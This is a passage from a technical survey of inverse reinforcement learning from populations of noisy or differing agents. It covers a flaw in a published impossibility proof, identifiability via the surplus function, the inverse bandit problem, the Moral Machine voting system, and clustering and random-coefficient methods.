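Here δ is a positive number to be chosen later. The common weights are (v, v) with v > 0. Action a is then worth v per step and the other two are worth v(1 − δ/2), so a is the best action for any δ. An agent with personal weights (w₁, w₂) prefers a to b if (1 + δ)w₂ > w₁, and prefers a to c if (1 + δ)w₁ > w₂. It therefore chooses a only if both of its weights are positive and neither is more than 1 + δ times the other. An agent that gives one feature more than 1 + δ times the weight of the other chooses b or c.

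Noothigattu and colleagues set v so that half of the agents have two positive weights. For standard normal noise this gives v ≈ 0.545, because each weight is then positive with probability 0.707, and 0.707² = 0.5. When δ is close to zero, hardly any agents have weights close enough to each other to choose a. As δ grows, the share that chooses a rises continuously towards one half, so it equals one third for some δ, which is about 2.3 for standard normal noise. The other two actions are mirror images of each other, so a third of the agents choose each.

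At that point a is worth 0.545 per step and b and c are worth slightly less than zero. Two thirds of the agents still choose b or c, so counting choices doesn't show which action is best. Proving the lemma also requires another weight vector that produces the same shares but has a different best action.

### The mistake in the proof

To get one, Noothigattu and colleagues add two features, which repeat the original numbers in a different order:

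| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | −δ/2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | −δ/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | −δ/2 | 1 | 1 | −δ/2 |

They compare the common weights (v, v, 0, 0), under which a is best, with (0, 0, v, v), under which b is best. In the proof, they argue that the first vector ignores features 3 and 4, which leaves the two-feature example, and that a third of the agents therefore choose each action. They apply the same reasoning to the second vector and features 1 and 2.

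But each agent acts on the common weights plus noise, and the noise affects all four weights. If the common weight on feature 4 is zero, an agent may still have a personal weight of 1 on it, which raises the value of a by 1 for that agent.

The vectors (v, v, 0, 0) and (0, 0, v, v) can produce the same data only if a and b are equally popular under (v, v, 0, 0). The paper doesn't give this argument, but it is short. Reversing the order of the four features swaps a's row with b's, leaves c's row unchanged, and turns (v, v, 0, 0) into (0, 0, v, v). It doesn't change the distribution of the noise, which is the same for every weight. The shares under (0, 0, v, v) are therefore the shares under (v, v, 0, 0) with a and b swapped.

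With Gaussian noise they aren't. If the noise on each weight has variance 1, the variance of the noise in an action's value is the squared length of its feature vector, and the covariance between two actions is the dot product of their feature vectors:

Var(a) = Var(b) = 1.5 + δ²/4,

Cov(a, c) = Cov(b, c) = 0.5 − 5δ/4.

The values of a and b are equally noisy and have the same relation to the value of c. The only difference is that a's mean is higher, by vδ/2. For every draw of the noise that leads an agent to choose b in spite of this, the draw with a's and b's noise exchanged leads it to choose a. The reverse doesn't hold, so more agents choose a than b. With v = 0.545 and δ ≈ 2.3, the shares are as follows:

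| Common weights | Choose a | Choose b | Choose c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (v, v, 0, 0) | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| (0, 0, v, v) | 25% | 40% | 35% |

A few hundred agents are enough to tell these populations apart.

The proof of the theorem takes the same step with six features and three weight vectors, each of which makes a different action best. However, the three vectors don't produce equal shares. The six features treat the three actions symmetrically, so with Gaussian noise the best action is also the most popular one, chosen by about 40% of agents, while 30% choose each of the others. If the shares were equal, an algorithm would have to respond to all three vectors in the same way. It would give at least one action a probability of one third or less, and under the vector that favours this action it would earn no more than the mixture. Because the shares differ, simply copying the most common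 action beats the mixture for these three vectors.

The conference version by Noothigattu and colleagues sketches the same proof, and no correction or reply seems to have appeared.

### What the average behaviour determines

A mistake in one proof leaves open whether some other environment would make the lemma true. For Gaussian noise, none does. The argument uses the average value that agents obtain by their own standards when the common weights are w:

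W(w) = E[ max_π (w + η)·μ(π) ].

Economists call this the surplus function, a name that *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) traces to Daniel McFadden. Assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the noise η and that the noise has a finite mean. The argument then has five steps:

1. For any fixed η, the best available value is the largest of several linear functions of w, so it is convex in w. An average of convex functions is convex, so W is convex.
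2. The gradient of W at w is the average feature expectations of the agents. A small change in w changes each agent's value by that change times the feature expectations of its current policy. In discrete choice theory this is the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem.
3. Suppose that w_a and w_b produce the same distribution of policies. Then W has the same gradient at both points, and a convex function with equal gradients at two points is a straight line between them.
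4. An average of convex functions can be straight only if almost all of them are. The best value is therefore straight between w_a + η and w_b + η for almost every η and, by continuity, for every η in the support of the noise. If the support contains zero, the noiseless best value, max_π w·μ(π), is straight between w_a and w_b.
5. Take a policy that is optimal at the midpoint between w_a and w_b. Its own value is also linear in w. It equals the best value at the midpoint and can't exceed it anywhere, so two straight lines touch in the middle without crossing. They must coincide, and the policy is optimal for both w_a and w_b.

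The support is the smallest closed set that contains the noise with probability 1, in the definition that *The mapping between utilities and choice probabilities* (2013) uses. It contains zero if deviations arbitrarily close to zero have positive probability, however rare they are. Gaussian noise meets this condition, and so does uniform noise between −1 and 1. For all such distributions the lemma is false, and the theorem fails with it. An algorithm that knows the noise distribution can look for weights that reproduce P(w*) and follow a policy that is optimal for them. (If several weight vectors fit, it should take one from the interior of the set they form, because a vector on the edge may have additional optimal policies that are not optimal under w*.)

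With two lanes, the argument reduces to the calculation for the wet road. Let x be the value of the fast lane minus that of the slow lane under the common weights. The slope of W with respect to x is the share of drivers in the fast lane. Because W is convex, this share never falls as x increases. With Gaussian noise it strictly increases, so each share corresponds to exactly one x.

The argument requires only the average feature expectations, not the whole distribution of policies. Apprenticeship learning and maximum-entropy IRL both match this average. If the noise distribution is known, the average determines the best policy, but both methods use it to reproduce the average agent.

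#### Earlier versions of the same idea

Economists have recovered values from noisy choices in this way for decades. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, studied people who make a sequence of decisions and receive a random shock to the value of each option. They proved that if an analyst knows the distribution of the shocks, and its density is positive everywhere, the analyst can turn the choice probabilities in any situation back into differences in value between the options. In one example, a couple decides each period whether to be sterilised. The analyst can estimate the choice probabilities from observed frequencies, and then doesn't have to solve the couple's lifetime problem again for each guess at their preferences.

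Their shocks are new in every period and are added to the values of actions, while the noise of like-minded agents is added to the weights and can persist across periods. This difference matters little in an environment with one state, because noise η on the weights adds φ(a)·η to the value of action a. The shocks to different actions are then correlated, but their joint distribution is known. According to the survey *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), the same inversion is the central step in estimating demand for competing products from their market shares.

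*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) proves a result closer to the general case. A solver picks the best of finitely many points for a linear objective with added noise. The solver's average choice determines the noiseless objective exactly if the noise has a positive, differentiable density and the points don't all lie in a lower-dimensional flat set. (The appendix prints the convexity inequality with its sign reversed, but the result is correct.) In IRL, the points are the feature expectations of the deterministic policies and the objective is w*. So if the feature expectations vary in all d directions, the agents' average behaviour determines w*, including its scale, and not only the best policy.

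If they vary in fewer directions, part of w* cannot be recovered. In the example with four features, the three actions form a triangle, which has only two dimensions. The data determine the differences in value between the actions, but not the components of w* in the remaining directions. Berthet and colleagues note that these directions don't matter for prediction. These directions may matter a great deal for transfer to a new environment, as with a single agent.

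### Noise that hides the best policy

The condition that zero lies in the support of the noise can't be dropped. In one counterexample, each agent can either act, which scores 1 on the only feature, or do nothing, which scores 0. An agent acts if w* + η > 0, and the noise η is uniform over two intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. For any w* between −1 and 1, the agents with positive noise act and the others don't, so exactly half of the population acts. The weights 0.5 and −0.5 therefore produce the same data, although acting is right only under 0.5.

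The conclusion of the theorem also holds in this environment. An algorithm that acts with probability p earns 0.5p if w* = 0.5 and −0.5p if w* = −0.5, while the mixture earns 0.25 and −0.25 respectively. If p ≤ 0.5, the algorithm does no better than the mixture when w* = 0.5, and if p > 0.5, it does no better when w* = −0.5. A similar pair of weights exists whenever the noise distribution leaves a gap around zero. The lemma is therefore true for exactly the continuous distributions whose support excludes zero.

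Such a population consists of camps with nobody near w*. For example, drivers might either love speed or hate it, and the common weight would be a midpoint that describes no one. If a few drivers hold moderate views, the best policy is identifiable in principle. But a small change in w* affects only the choices of people who are close to indifferent, so an analyst would need a very large sample to detect it.

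#### When the noise distribution is unknown

The calculation for the wet road used σ = 0.1. If σ were unknown but the noise were known to be Gaussian and equally large on all weights, the data would still determine w*/σ. This has the same optimal policies as w*, so only the scale would be lost, as with an unknown temperature.

The best policy can become unidentifiable if people disagree more about some features than about others. Suppose that three actions each have a feature of their own and that 34% of agents choose A, 33% choose B and 33% choose C. Both of these populations fit the data:

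| Population | Mean value of A | Standard deviation for A | Mean value of B and C | Standard deviation for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is best | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A is worst | −0.33 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

At the same mean, an option gets more first choices when opinions of it vary more. If all three means were zero and only A had a standard deviation of 2, about 40% of agents would choose A. Agents who strongly favor A choose it, while those who strongly dislike it affect the shares no more than those who dislike it slightly. No number of additional agents would help the analyst tell the two populations apart.

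The problem can arise even with two options. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, say it is well known but rarely stated that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise. Suppose that option x is worth 0.1 less than option y under the common weights. Let the noise in the comparison favour x by 1 for 60% of people and favour y by 1.5 for the other 40%, so that it averages zero. Then 60% of people choose the worse option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite an empirical study whose conclusion depended on the assumption about noise. The data supported alternatives to expected utility theory when the noise was assumed to be equally large in all choices, but the alternatives no longer improved on the theory once the size of the noise could vary.

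The usual remedy is to assume that the noise is symmetric about zero. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) makes this assumption because, without some restriction on the noise, experimental choices could never count as evidence against stable preferences. If each weight has independent noise that is symmetric about zero, the noise in the difference between two actions' rewards is symmetric too, so a majority of agents can't prefer the one that is worse under the common weights.

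Assuming symmetric noise isn't enough to identify the best of three actions, because both populations in the table have symmetric noise. But an analyst who can put the agents into several environments with two actions each can rank the actions under w* without knowing the shape or size of the noise. For example, only 44% of agents choose A over B if A is worst, compared with slightly more than half if A is best.

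Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require symmetry. People decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and response times can therefore show whether the minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Let p be the share that chooses x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the fractions of x-choosers and y-choosers who have decided by time t. If

(1 − p)·F_y(t) ≤ p·F_x(t) for every t,

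then x is at least as good as y on average, whatever the noise distribution. In words, at every moment at least as many people have already chosen x as have chosen y. In the example of the 60% who choose the worse option, the condition fails. The people who choose y prefer it by 1.6 and decide quickly, while those who choose x prefer it by only 0.9. At first, y is in the lead, and the analyst draws no conclusion.

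The method needs response times, which recordings of drivers rarely contain in usable form. Pooling data from different people also requires assuming that a preference of a given strength leads to roughly the same response speed in all of them, though independent random variation in speed is not a problem.

### The inverse multi-armed bandit

Despite their lemma, Noothigattu and colleagues looked for cases in which an algorithm can beat the mixture. They studied environments with a single state, known as multi-armed bandits after slot machines with several levers. Each arm j has a known feature vector xⱼ and is worth w·xⱼ to an agent with weights w. Every agent pulls the arm that is best for its own weights, the noise is Gaussian, and the analyst sees how many agents pull each arm. They call the task of recovering w* from these shares the inverse multi-armed bandit problem. (*The Assistive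 Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) uses nearly the same name for a different problem, in which one person is still learning what the arms pay while an observer tries to infer it from that person's choices.)

Let Q(w)ₖ be the share of agents who would pull arm k if the common weights were w, and let Q̃ₖ be the observed share. The algorithm looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy

−Σₖ Q̃ₖ log Q(w)ₖ.

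Minimising the cross-entropy amounts to maximum likelihood. If some w reproduces the observed shares exactly, it attains the minimum. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the closest fit. Solving Q(w) = Q̃ directly would be hard because that condition isn't convex.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the minimisation is convex if, for each arm k, the differences xₖ − xⱼ to all the other arms are linearly independent. Gradient descent then can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. With m arms, arm k is best for an agent when all m − 1 differences have positive value for that agent. If the differences are linearly independent, the probability of this is given by the distribution function of an (m − 1)-dimensional Gaussian, and the logarithm of that function is concave. Linear independence requires at least m − 1 features, so with three features the method would cover at most four arms.

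That limit is unnecessary, because the minimisation is convex for any number of arms and features if the noise has a log-concave density, as Gaussian noise does. The weights for which a given arm is best form a convex set, and by András Prékopa's theorem on log-concave densities, the probability that w + η falls in a convex set is a log-concave function of w for such noise.

With many arms, computing the shares is the harder task, as they have no simple formula when the noise is correlated across arms. *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit* (2026) treats the inversion as a known convex problem and introduces a fast way to compute the shares and their derivatives for many arms.

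Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a test of whether the best arm is identifiable. After finding weights that fit, the analyst solves the problem again for each other arm, requiring that arm to beat the one found first. If a constrained solution fits the shares equally well, the data don't determine the best arm. This can't happen with Gaussian noise and exact shares, by the convexity argument. The test is still useful with a finite sample, because a constrained solution that fits almost as well is a sign that the first answer may be wrong.

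#### Experiments where the most common choice is wrong

In most randomly generated bandits the best arm is also the most popular one, so an analyst could find it by counting choices. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore tested their algorithm on the two-feature example with the features doubled: (1, 1) for arm 1, (2, −δ) for arm 2 and (−δ, 2) for arm 3. The common weights are (1, 1), so arm 1 is always best. For each setting, they ran 1,000 simulations of 500 agents and recorded how often the algorithm identified arm 1 and how often arm 1 was the most common choice.

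With σ = 1, the most common choice is almost always wrong when δ is well below 1 and almost always right when δ is well above 1. The algorithm reaches a success rate of 100% while δ is still far below 1. At δ = 0.5, for example, only about 22% of agents pull arm 1, while 39% pull each of the others. Pulling the arms in these proportions earns about 1.61 per pull, compared with 2 for arm 1. The algorithm fails only when δ is extremely close to zero, because the range of weights for which arm 1 is best is then so narrow that a small error in the shares moves the estimate out of it. A mistake then loses very little reward, since the other arms are worth 2 − δ.

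The results are similar when δ stays at 1 and the noise varies. The most common choice becomes wrong at around σ = 1. The algorithm still succeeds almost every time at considerably higher noise levels, and then gets worse. At σ = 5, only about 14% of agents pull the best arm. At high noise, reliability increased with the number of agents, from 250 to 500 to 1,000.

In these simulations, the algorithm used the correct noise distribution, including σ. The results confirm that the inversion works with a realistic number of agents, but they don't show what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong distribution. Since the algorithm is meant to overrule the most common choice, a wrong distribution could make it replace a good arm with a bad one.

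#### More than one state

Noothigattu and colleagues considered it very difficult to extend the method beyond bandits. The most relevant theory they knew, by Syed and Schapire, requires the sign of every weight in advance, and some like-minded agents may value a feature that others dislike. The convexity argument doesn't need the signs, however, and it holds for any number of states. In place of the cross-entropy, the analyst can minimise

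W(w) − w·φ̄,

where φ̄ is again the average of the recorded features. This function is convex, and its gradient is the average that the model predicts for weights w minus the average in the data. Apart from a constant, it is the Fenchel–Young loss that Berthet and colleagues use to train models on the output of a noisy solver. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) applies losses of this type to a broader class of choice models.

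To estimate the gradient, the analyst adds random noise to the current weights, finds the optimal policy for the noisy weights and records its feature expectations. One draw of noise per step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Berthet and colleagues used a single draw when they trained a neural network on 10,000 images of game maps, each labelled with its lowest-cost route. The network learned to assign costs to the terrain, and after a few passes through the data it accurately predicted the lowest-cost routes on new maps. This task resembles IRL from noisy agents, but the routes in the data were exactly optimal, and the test scored only the predicted routes, not the learned costs.

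#### How many agents the inversion needs

Berthet and colleagues also show how fast the estimate improves. For n independent observations, the error in the estimated vector is approximately normal with covariance

H⁻¹ Σ H⁻¹ / n,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of W at the true vector and Σ is the covariance of the observed choices. H plays the same role for the crowd as the information matrix does for a single agent. When the noise is large compared with w*, H shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, while Σ hardly changes. The standard error then grows in proportion to σ, and the number of agents required grows with its square.

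On the wet road with σ = 0.1, about 48 drivers are enough to put the estimated difference between the lanes two standard errors from zero. With σ = 1, the share in the fast lane rises from 36% to 48.5%, and the same precision takes about 4,600 drivers. A share this close to one half also makes the result more sensitive to the assumed noise distribution. If the noise were slightly skewed, so that 3% more drivers overrated the fast lane than underrated it, the analyst could choose the wrong lane, and adding drivers would only make the analyst more confident in that choice.

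## Inferring each agent's weights first and then combining them

Inferring the common weights w* from the agents' combined choices requires the noise distribution, which an analyst seldom knows. Running IRL on each agent separately and averaging the inferred weights does not require it, but the average need not approach w*. It would if each estimate equalled the agent's true weights plus an error with mean zero, because the errors would cancel. However, the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally only narrows its weights down to a cone of vectors, and the algorithm needs some rule to pick one point from that cone. Nothing guarantees that the resulting errors average out to zero.

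Suppose the rule assigns the point s(π) to every agent with policy π, and let P(π) be the share of agents with that policy. As the number of agents grows, the average of the inferred weights approaches

Σ_π P(π) s(π).

The agents affect this sum only through the shares. More agents make the shares more accurate, but they don't change the points.

### An average of signs

In an invented example with one state and two features, the four actions have feature vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each agent chooses the action whose signs match those of its weights, so an observer learns the sign of each weight but not its size. Each agent's weights are the common weights, (0.5, 2), plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. About 69% of agents then have a positive first weight, and about 98% have a positive second weight.

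If no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, a maximum-margin rule sets every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to −1. The average is then 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 for the first feature and 0.977 − 0.023 = 0.95 for the second. Judging by these averages, the second feature matters only 2.5 times as much as the first, when it actually matters four times as much.

Now someone proposes an option with features (1, −0.3). Under the true common weights it is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so doing nothing would be better. Under the average of the inferred weights it is worth 0.38 − 0.29 ≈ +0.10. With a million agents the standard error of each average is below 0.001, and the answer is still wrong. Other rules give other answers:

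| Points assigned to positive and negative weights | Average | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 for both features | (0.38, 0.95) | +0.10 |
| ±1 for the first, ±2 for the second | (0.38, 1.91) | −0.19 |
| 1.01 or −0.64 for the first, 2.06 or −0.37 for the second | (0.5, 2) | −0.1 |

Rawat and Rust relay the criticism that margin methods require a demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. In the example, this gives an agent who barely likes the first feature the same weight on it as one who likes it strongly. A more neutral rule doesn't necessarily help. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the neutral prior behind their centroids can favour one policy over another when only the discount factor changes.

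The method in the last row of the table gets the right answer because it assigns each agent the mean weight of all agents with the same sign. But computing those means requires the distribution of weights in the population, which an analyst who studies one agent at a time doesn't have.

Averaging works if each agent's behaviour identifies its weights, as it can for entropy-regularised agents with suitable features and a known temperature. Even then, each agent's record has to be long. If an agent chose between two actions ten times and always chose the same one, its maximum-likelihood weights are infinite.

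### The moral judgements of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu and Procaccia had used the two-step method before they studied like-minded agents. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data consist of 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Each option has 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, the number of each of 20 types of character, and the total number of characters.

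For each person i, the system finds the weights βᵢ that make the recorded answers most likely, if the person prefers option x to option z with probability

Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)),

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. It then averages the βᵢ to get β̄. In a dilemma it picks the option with the highest β̄·x.

Averaging the weights already determines the outcome, so the choice among common voting rules hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under the averaged model, the option with the highest β̄·x wins or ties under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse for gaining support. Most common rules meet these conditions.

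They justify the plain average by arguing that it brings the model's utility for each option as close as possible to the average of the individual utilities. They would have preferred the model closest to the population's distribution of rankings, but saw no straightforward way to compute it. The two aims can conflict. Suppose that 70% of people favour x over z with a strength of 1, and 30% favour z with a strength of 3. The mean preference for x over z is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the system picks z, even though the individual models together predict that about 59% of answers would favour x.

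The average also assumes that everyone's weights are on the same scale. The model sets the same noise level for everyone's answers, so a person who answers more consistently gets larger weights and has more influence on β̄. That person may have stronger moral views or may just have read the questions more carefully.

Fourteen comparisons also cannot determine 23 weights. If the 14 differences x − z are linearly independent, some weight vector agrees with all of a person's answers. Multiplying that vector by ever larger numbers then raises the likelihood towards 1 without reaching a maximum. The estimated weights therefore depend on where the optimiser starts and when it stops, which amounts to another rule for picking a point from a cone of weight vectors.

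On 3,000 test dilemmas, the system's choice matched the winner of a Borda count, which awards points by rank, in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. The votes came from the fitted models rather than from people, so these figures show that averaging loses little of the information in the models, but not that the models are right.

Simulations with known weights test this. With 20 voters, 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models produced the correct winner out of five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, accuracy fell to 74.6%. Doubling the voters to 40 with 10 features raised accuracy to 89.3%, so some of the error cancels.

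Noothigattu and colleagues object to a similar shortcut in a system for allocating kidneys, which used the probability that people would favour a type of patient as the social value of a transplant. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable. They also concede that it is contentious to let gender or profession affect who lives. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the use of such data as a benchmark for ethics. It notes that Edmond Awad, who worked on both the website's main study and the voting system, said the original purpose was purely descriptive.

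Noothigattu and colleagues point to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) as a way to deal with the shortage of answers. The paper analyses data from the same website and assumes that individual weights come from a common distribution. Millions of answers therefore help to estimate each person's weights, which makes the predictions of people's comparisons more accurate.

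### Estimating the population and its members together

In the sign example, a common distribution lets the analyst estimate each agent's weights without choosing an arbitrary point in its cone. Suppose the analyst knows that the weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but not their means. The analyst can guess the means, compute each agent's expected weights given its signs, and use the average of these as the next guess. Starting from (0, 0), the guesses are (0.31, 0.76), then (0.42, 1.11), and eventually (0.5, 2). Each agent's estimate is then the average over its cone under the estimated distribution.

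The answer still depends on the assumed spread. If the analyst assumed a standard deviation of 0.25 for the second weight, the same data would lead to (0.5, 0.5), and the new option would seem to be worth +0.35.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applies this idea to full MDPs, with the spread also unknown. In one of its models, each agent has its own reward and temperature, both drawn from population distributions with unknown parameters. The rewards are non-negative and sum to one over the states, which keeps their scale separate from the temperature. The simplest algorithm draws many candidate populations, draws rewards and temperatures for the agents from each, and gives more weight to candidates that make all the recorded behaviour likely.

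The choice rule separates real differences between agents from estimation error. It implies how much the records of identical agents would vary by chance, and the model attributes any further variation to differences in reward. If the rule is wrong, the model divides the variation incorrectly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call the usual softmax rule "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offer a second model that starts from a prior on how far each agent falls short of optimal behaviour.

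They tested the softmax version on random environments with one 50-step demonstration for each reward. As the number of different rewards grew, the multitask model did better, while a model that assumed a single shared reward slowly got worse. The simulated rewards came from the kind of hierarchical distribution the multitask model assumes. They also scored policies by each agent's own reward, so the results don't show how well either model would recover a common vector.

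Estimating the differences between people makes the estimate of their common reward less precise, even if all the assumptions hold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives the variance of a common reward learned from people with varied preferences. The formula includes a term that is absent if everyone has the same preferences, because the data are used to estimate the variation as well as the reward.

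### Sorting agents into groups

Another assumption is that a population consists of a few groups, each with one reward. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, alternate between two steps:

1. Compute the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group. This is proportional to the group's size times the probability that an agent with the group's reward would take the recorded actions.
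2. Run IRL for each group on all the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities.

One experiment used 12 trajectories from two simulated experts in a small grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The algorithm was allowed five groups, and it found the two styles plus three duplicates. It split ambiguous trajectories between the groups.

For a new driver, the method averages the groups' rewards, weighting each by the probability that the driver belongs to that group, and plans using the averaged reward. If the groups' rewards are correct and on a common scale, the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest expected value, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. In a highway simulator where one person imitated four driving styles, the method worked better than learning from the new driver alone or treating all the recordings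 as the work of one driver.

The analyst has to set the maximum number of groups. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim remove this requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new group. A trajectory is more likely to join a group if the group is large and its reward explains the trajectory well. They argue against running IRL on every trajectory and grouping the rewards afterwards, because a single trajectory often contains too little data to estimate a reward reliably.

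Their highway test used three simulated driving styles, with three recordings of each. The table gives the average value lost by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one:

| Method | Recorded drivers | New driver |
|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each trajectory | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 0.82 |
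| Choi and Kim, uniform prior | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Allowing exactly the right number of groups gave the worst result, because the algorithm often got stuck in a poor grouping. Choi and Kim's method found 3.3 groups on average. On 12 recordings of four people playing a Mario game, it found five groups and put one recording in the wrong player's group.

Both methods treat everyone in a group as having the same reward and count any variation within the group as noise in the choices. This works for drivers who want either the shortest route or the best scenery, but less well for like-minded agents, because their weights are scattered around w*. With long enough records, the Dirichlet process would keep dividing these agents into smaller groups.

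### Differences along a few shared dimensions

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows every agent its own reward but limits how the agents can differ. It represents each of the N agents by a row of numbers, which are the log-odds of each action against a fixed reference action in each state. The paper assumes that every row is a weighted sum of the same k patterns, where k is much smaller than N. The method estimates the patterns from all the agents together, so it has to estimate only k numbers for each agent. It treats variation that doesn't fit the k patterns as estimation error.

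This lets the analyst predict what an agent would do in states that only other agents have visited. The agents who visit a state must together differ along all k dimensions, or some of the differences cannot be observed there. An experiment confirmed that which agents are observed matters more than the number of visits. Deleting observations from the agents who revealed most about one dimension increased the error along that dimension much more than deleting the same number from other agents.

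The paper compares the inferred rewards with the true ones in states that an agent never visited. With 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, the correlations were:

| Simulated environment | Shared patterns | Separate IRL | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Maze of four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Methods that fitted one reward to all agents did poorly. The new method was also 4 to 13 times faster than the separate IRL method in the table, because it infers a reward from behaviour once per pattern instead of once per agent.

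These environments are synthetic, and the simulated rewards varied along only four dimensions. Even if rewards are linear in a few features, the log-odds may not follow a few patterns, because planning is not linear. Sharing patterns can't resolve the ambiguity that remains even when an agent's policy is known exactly. To resolve it, the method relies on its looser version of the anchor-action condition, which is the same for all agents. If the agents' true rewards don't all satisfy that condition, the method will infer the wrong rewards no matter how much data it has.

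### Why the options have to vary

Economists use the term "random-coefficient models" for models in which people's weights vary. Their main question about these models is whether the whole distribution of weights can be recovered from choices without assuming, for example, that it is normal or that there is a fixed number of groups. In the sign example it can't, because the shares of the four actions add up to one and so give only three independent numbers, which many different distributions can produce.

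In one such population, the second weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and in another it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The first weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in both. About 98% of agents in each population have a positive second weight, so the four shares are identical. But if the analyst offers the agents the option (1, −0.3), 46% of the first population and 64% of the second will accept it. Each new set of options divides the space of weights along different lines, and the agents' choices show how many of them lie on each side.

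If agents never make mistakes, even unlimited variation reveals only the directions of their weight vectors, but the average of those vectors also depends on their lengths. The logit model puts all agents' weights in the same unit by adding random shocks with a known distribution to the values of the options. However, if the size of the shocks differs between agents, that difference appears as a difference in their estimated weights.

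*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that in this model the choice shares determine the distribution of weights, whatever its shape. The proof needs only small variations in the options, whereas related proofs need a feature that varies over an enormous range.

A case with one feature shows why small variations can be enough. Suppose that everyone values an option at 1 + βx, where x is its feature and β varies between people, and the alternative is worth 0. If g is the logistic function, the share who choose the option is

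P(x) = E[g(1 + βx)].

At x = 0, P has slope g′(1)E[β] and second derivative g″(1)E[β²]. Each further derivative gives another moment of β, and together the moments determine the distribution of β if extreme values are rare enough.

In practice, if x varies only slightly, it may take a huge sample to tell two distributions of β apart. Suppose β is 1 for everyone in one population, while in another it is 0 for half the people and 2 for the other half. At x = 0.1, the shares are 75.03% and 74.98%, and it would take more than 3 million choices to separate them by two standard errors. At x = 3, the shares are 98.2% and 86.5%, and a few dozen choices would be enough.

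Bajari, Fox and Ryan (2007), in *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models*, offer a simple way to estimate the distribution. The analyst lists many candidate weight vectors and computes the choices each one predicts for every set of options. The predicted shares for the population are a weighted sum of these predictions, so a linear regression that rules out negative proportions can estimate how common each candidate is. A longer list can approximate any distribution. Fox, Kim and colleagues, in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, note that the analyst doesn't have to re-solve a complicated model at each step of the fit. In IRL, this would mean planning once for each candidate in each environment.

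This approach assumes the analyst knows which options each person had. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare, transport the person can't use, or activities missing from the data. If a model gives everyone the same options, these constraints will appear as differences in taste, and adding more people with the same constraints won't correct the error.

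## Agents that make mistakes or differ in skill

Differences in skill can also look like differences in taste. A learner driver who keeps to the slow lane on a dry road may care a lot about comfort, or may want exactly what Ann wants but not yet drive well enough to get it. If all the agents share one reward and differ only in how well they pursue it, their mistakes can help identify that reward, provided the analyst knows something about how much reward the mistakes lose.

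### A limit on an agent's loss

Suppose an expert takes the fast lane on the dry road, a choice that both Ann's weights and Ben's explain. A learner with the same weights as the expert keeps to the slow lane, and a driving instructor can vouch that this lowers the learner's total value by at most 1. The fast lane is better by 0.8 under Ann's weights and by 3.2 under Ben's, so the analyst can rule out Ben's. The expert's choice alone would show that the fast lane is better, but it wouldn't limit how much better it can be.

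In general, a policy π loses at most ε under the weights w if

w·(μ(π′) − μ(π)) ≤ ε for every policy π′.

These inequalities are linear in w, and with ε = 0 they are the conditions for an optimal agent. When ε is positive, the scale of the weights matters, because dividing all the weights by ten divides every loss by ten. Ann's weights and Ben's both add up to 1, so the comparison is fair.

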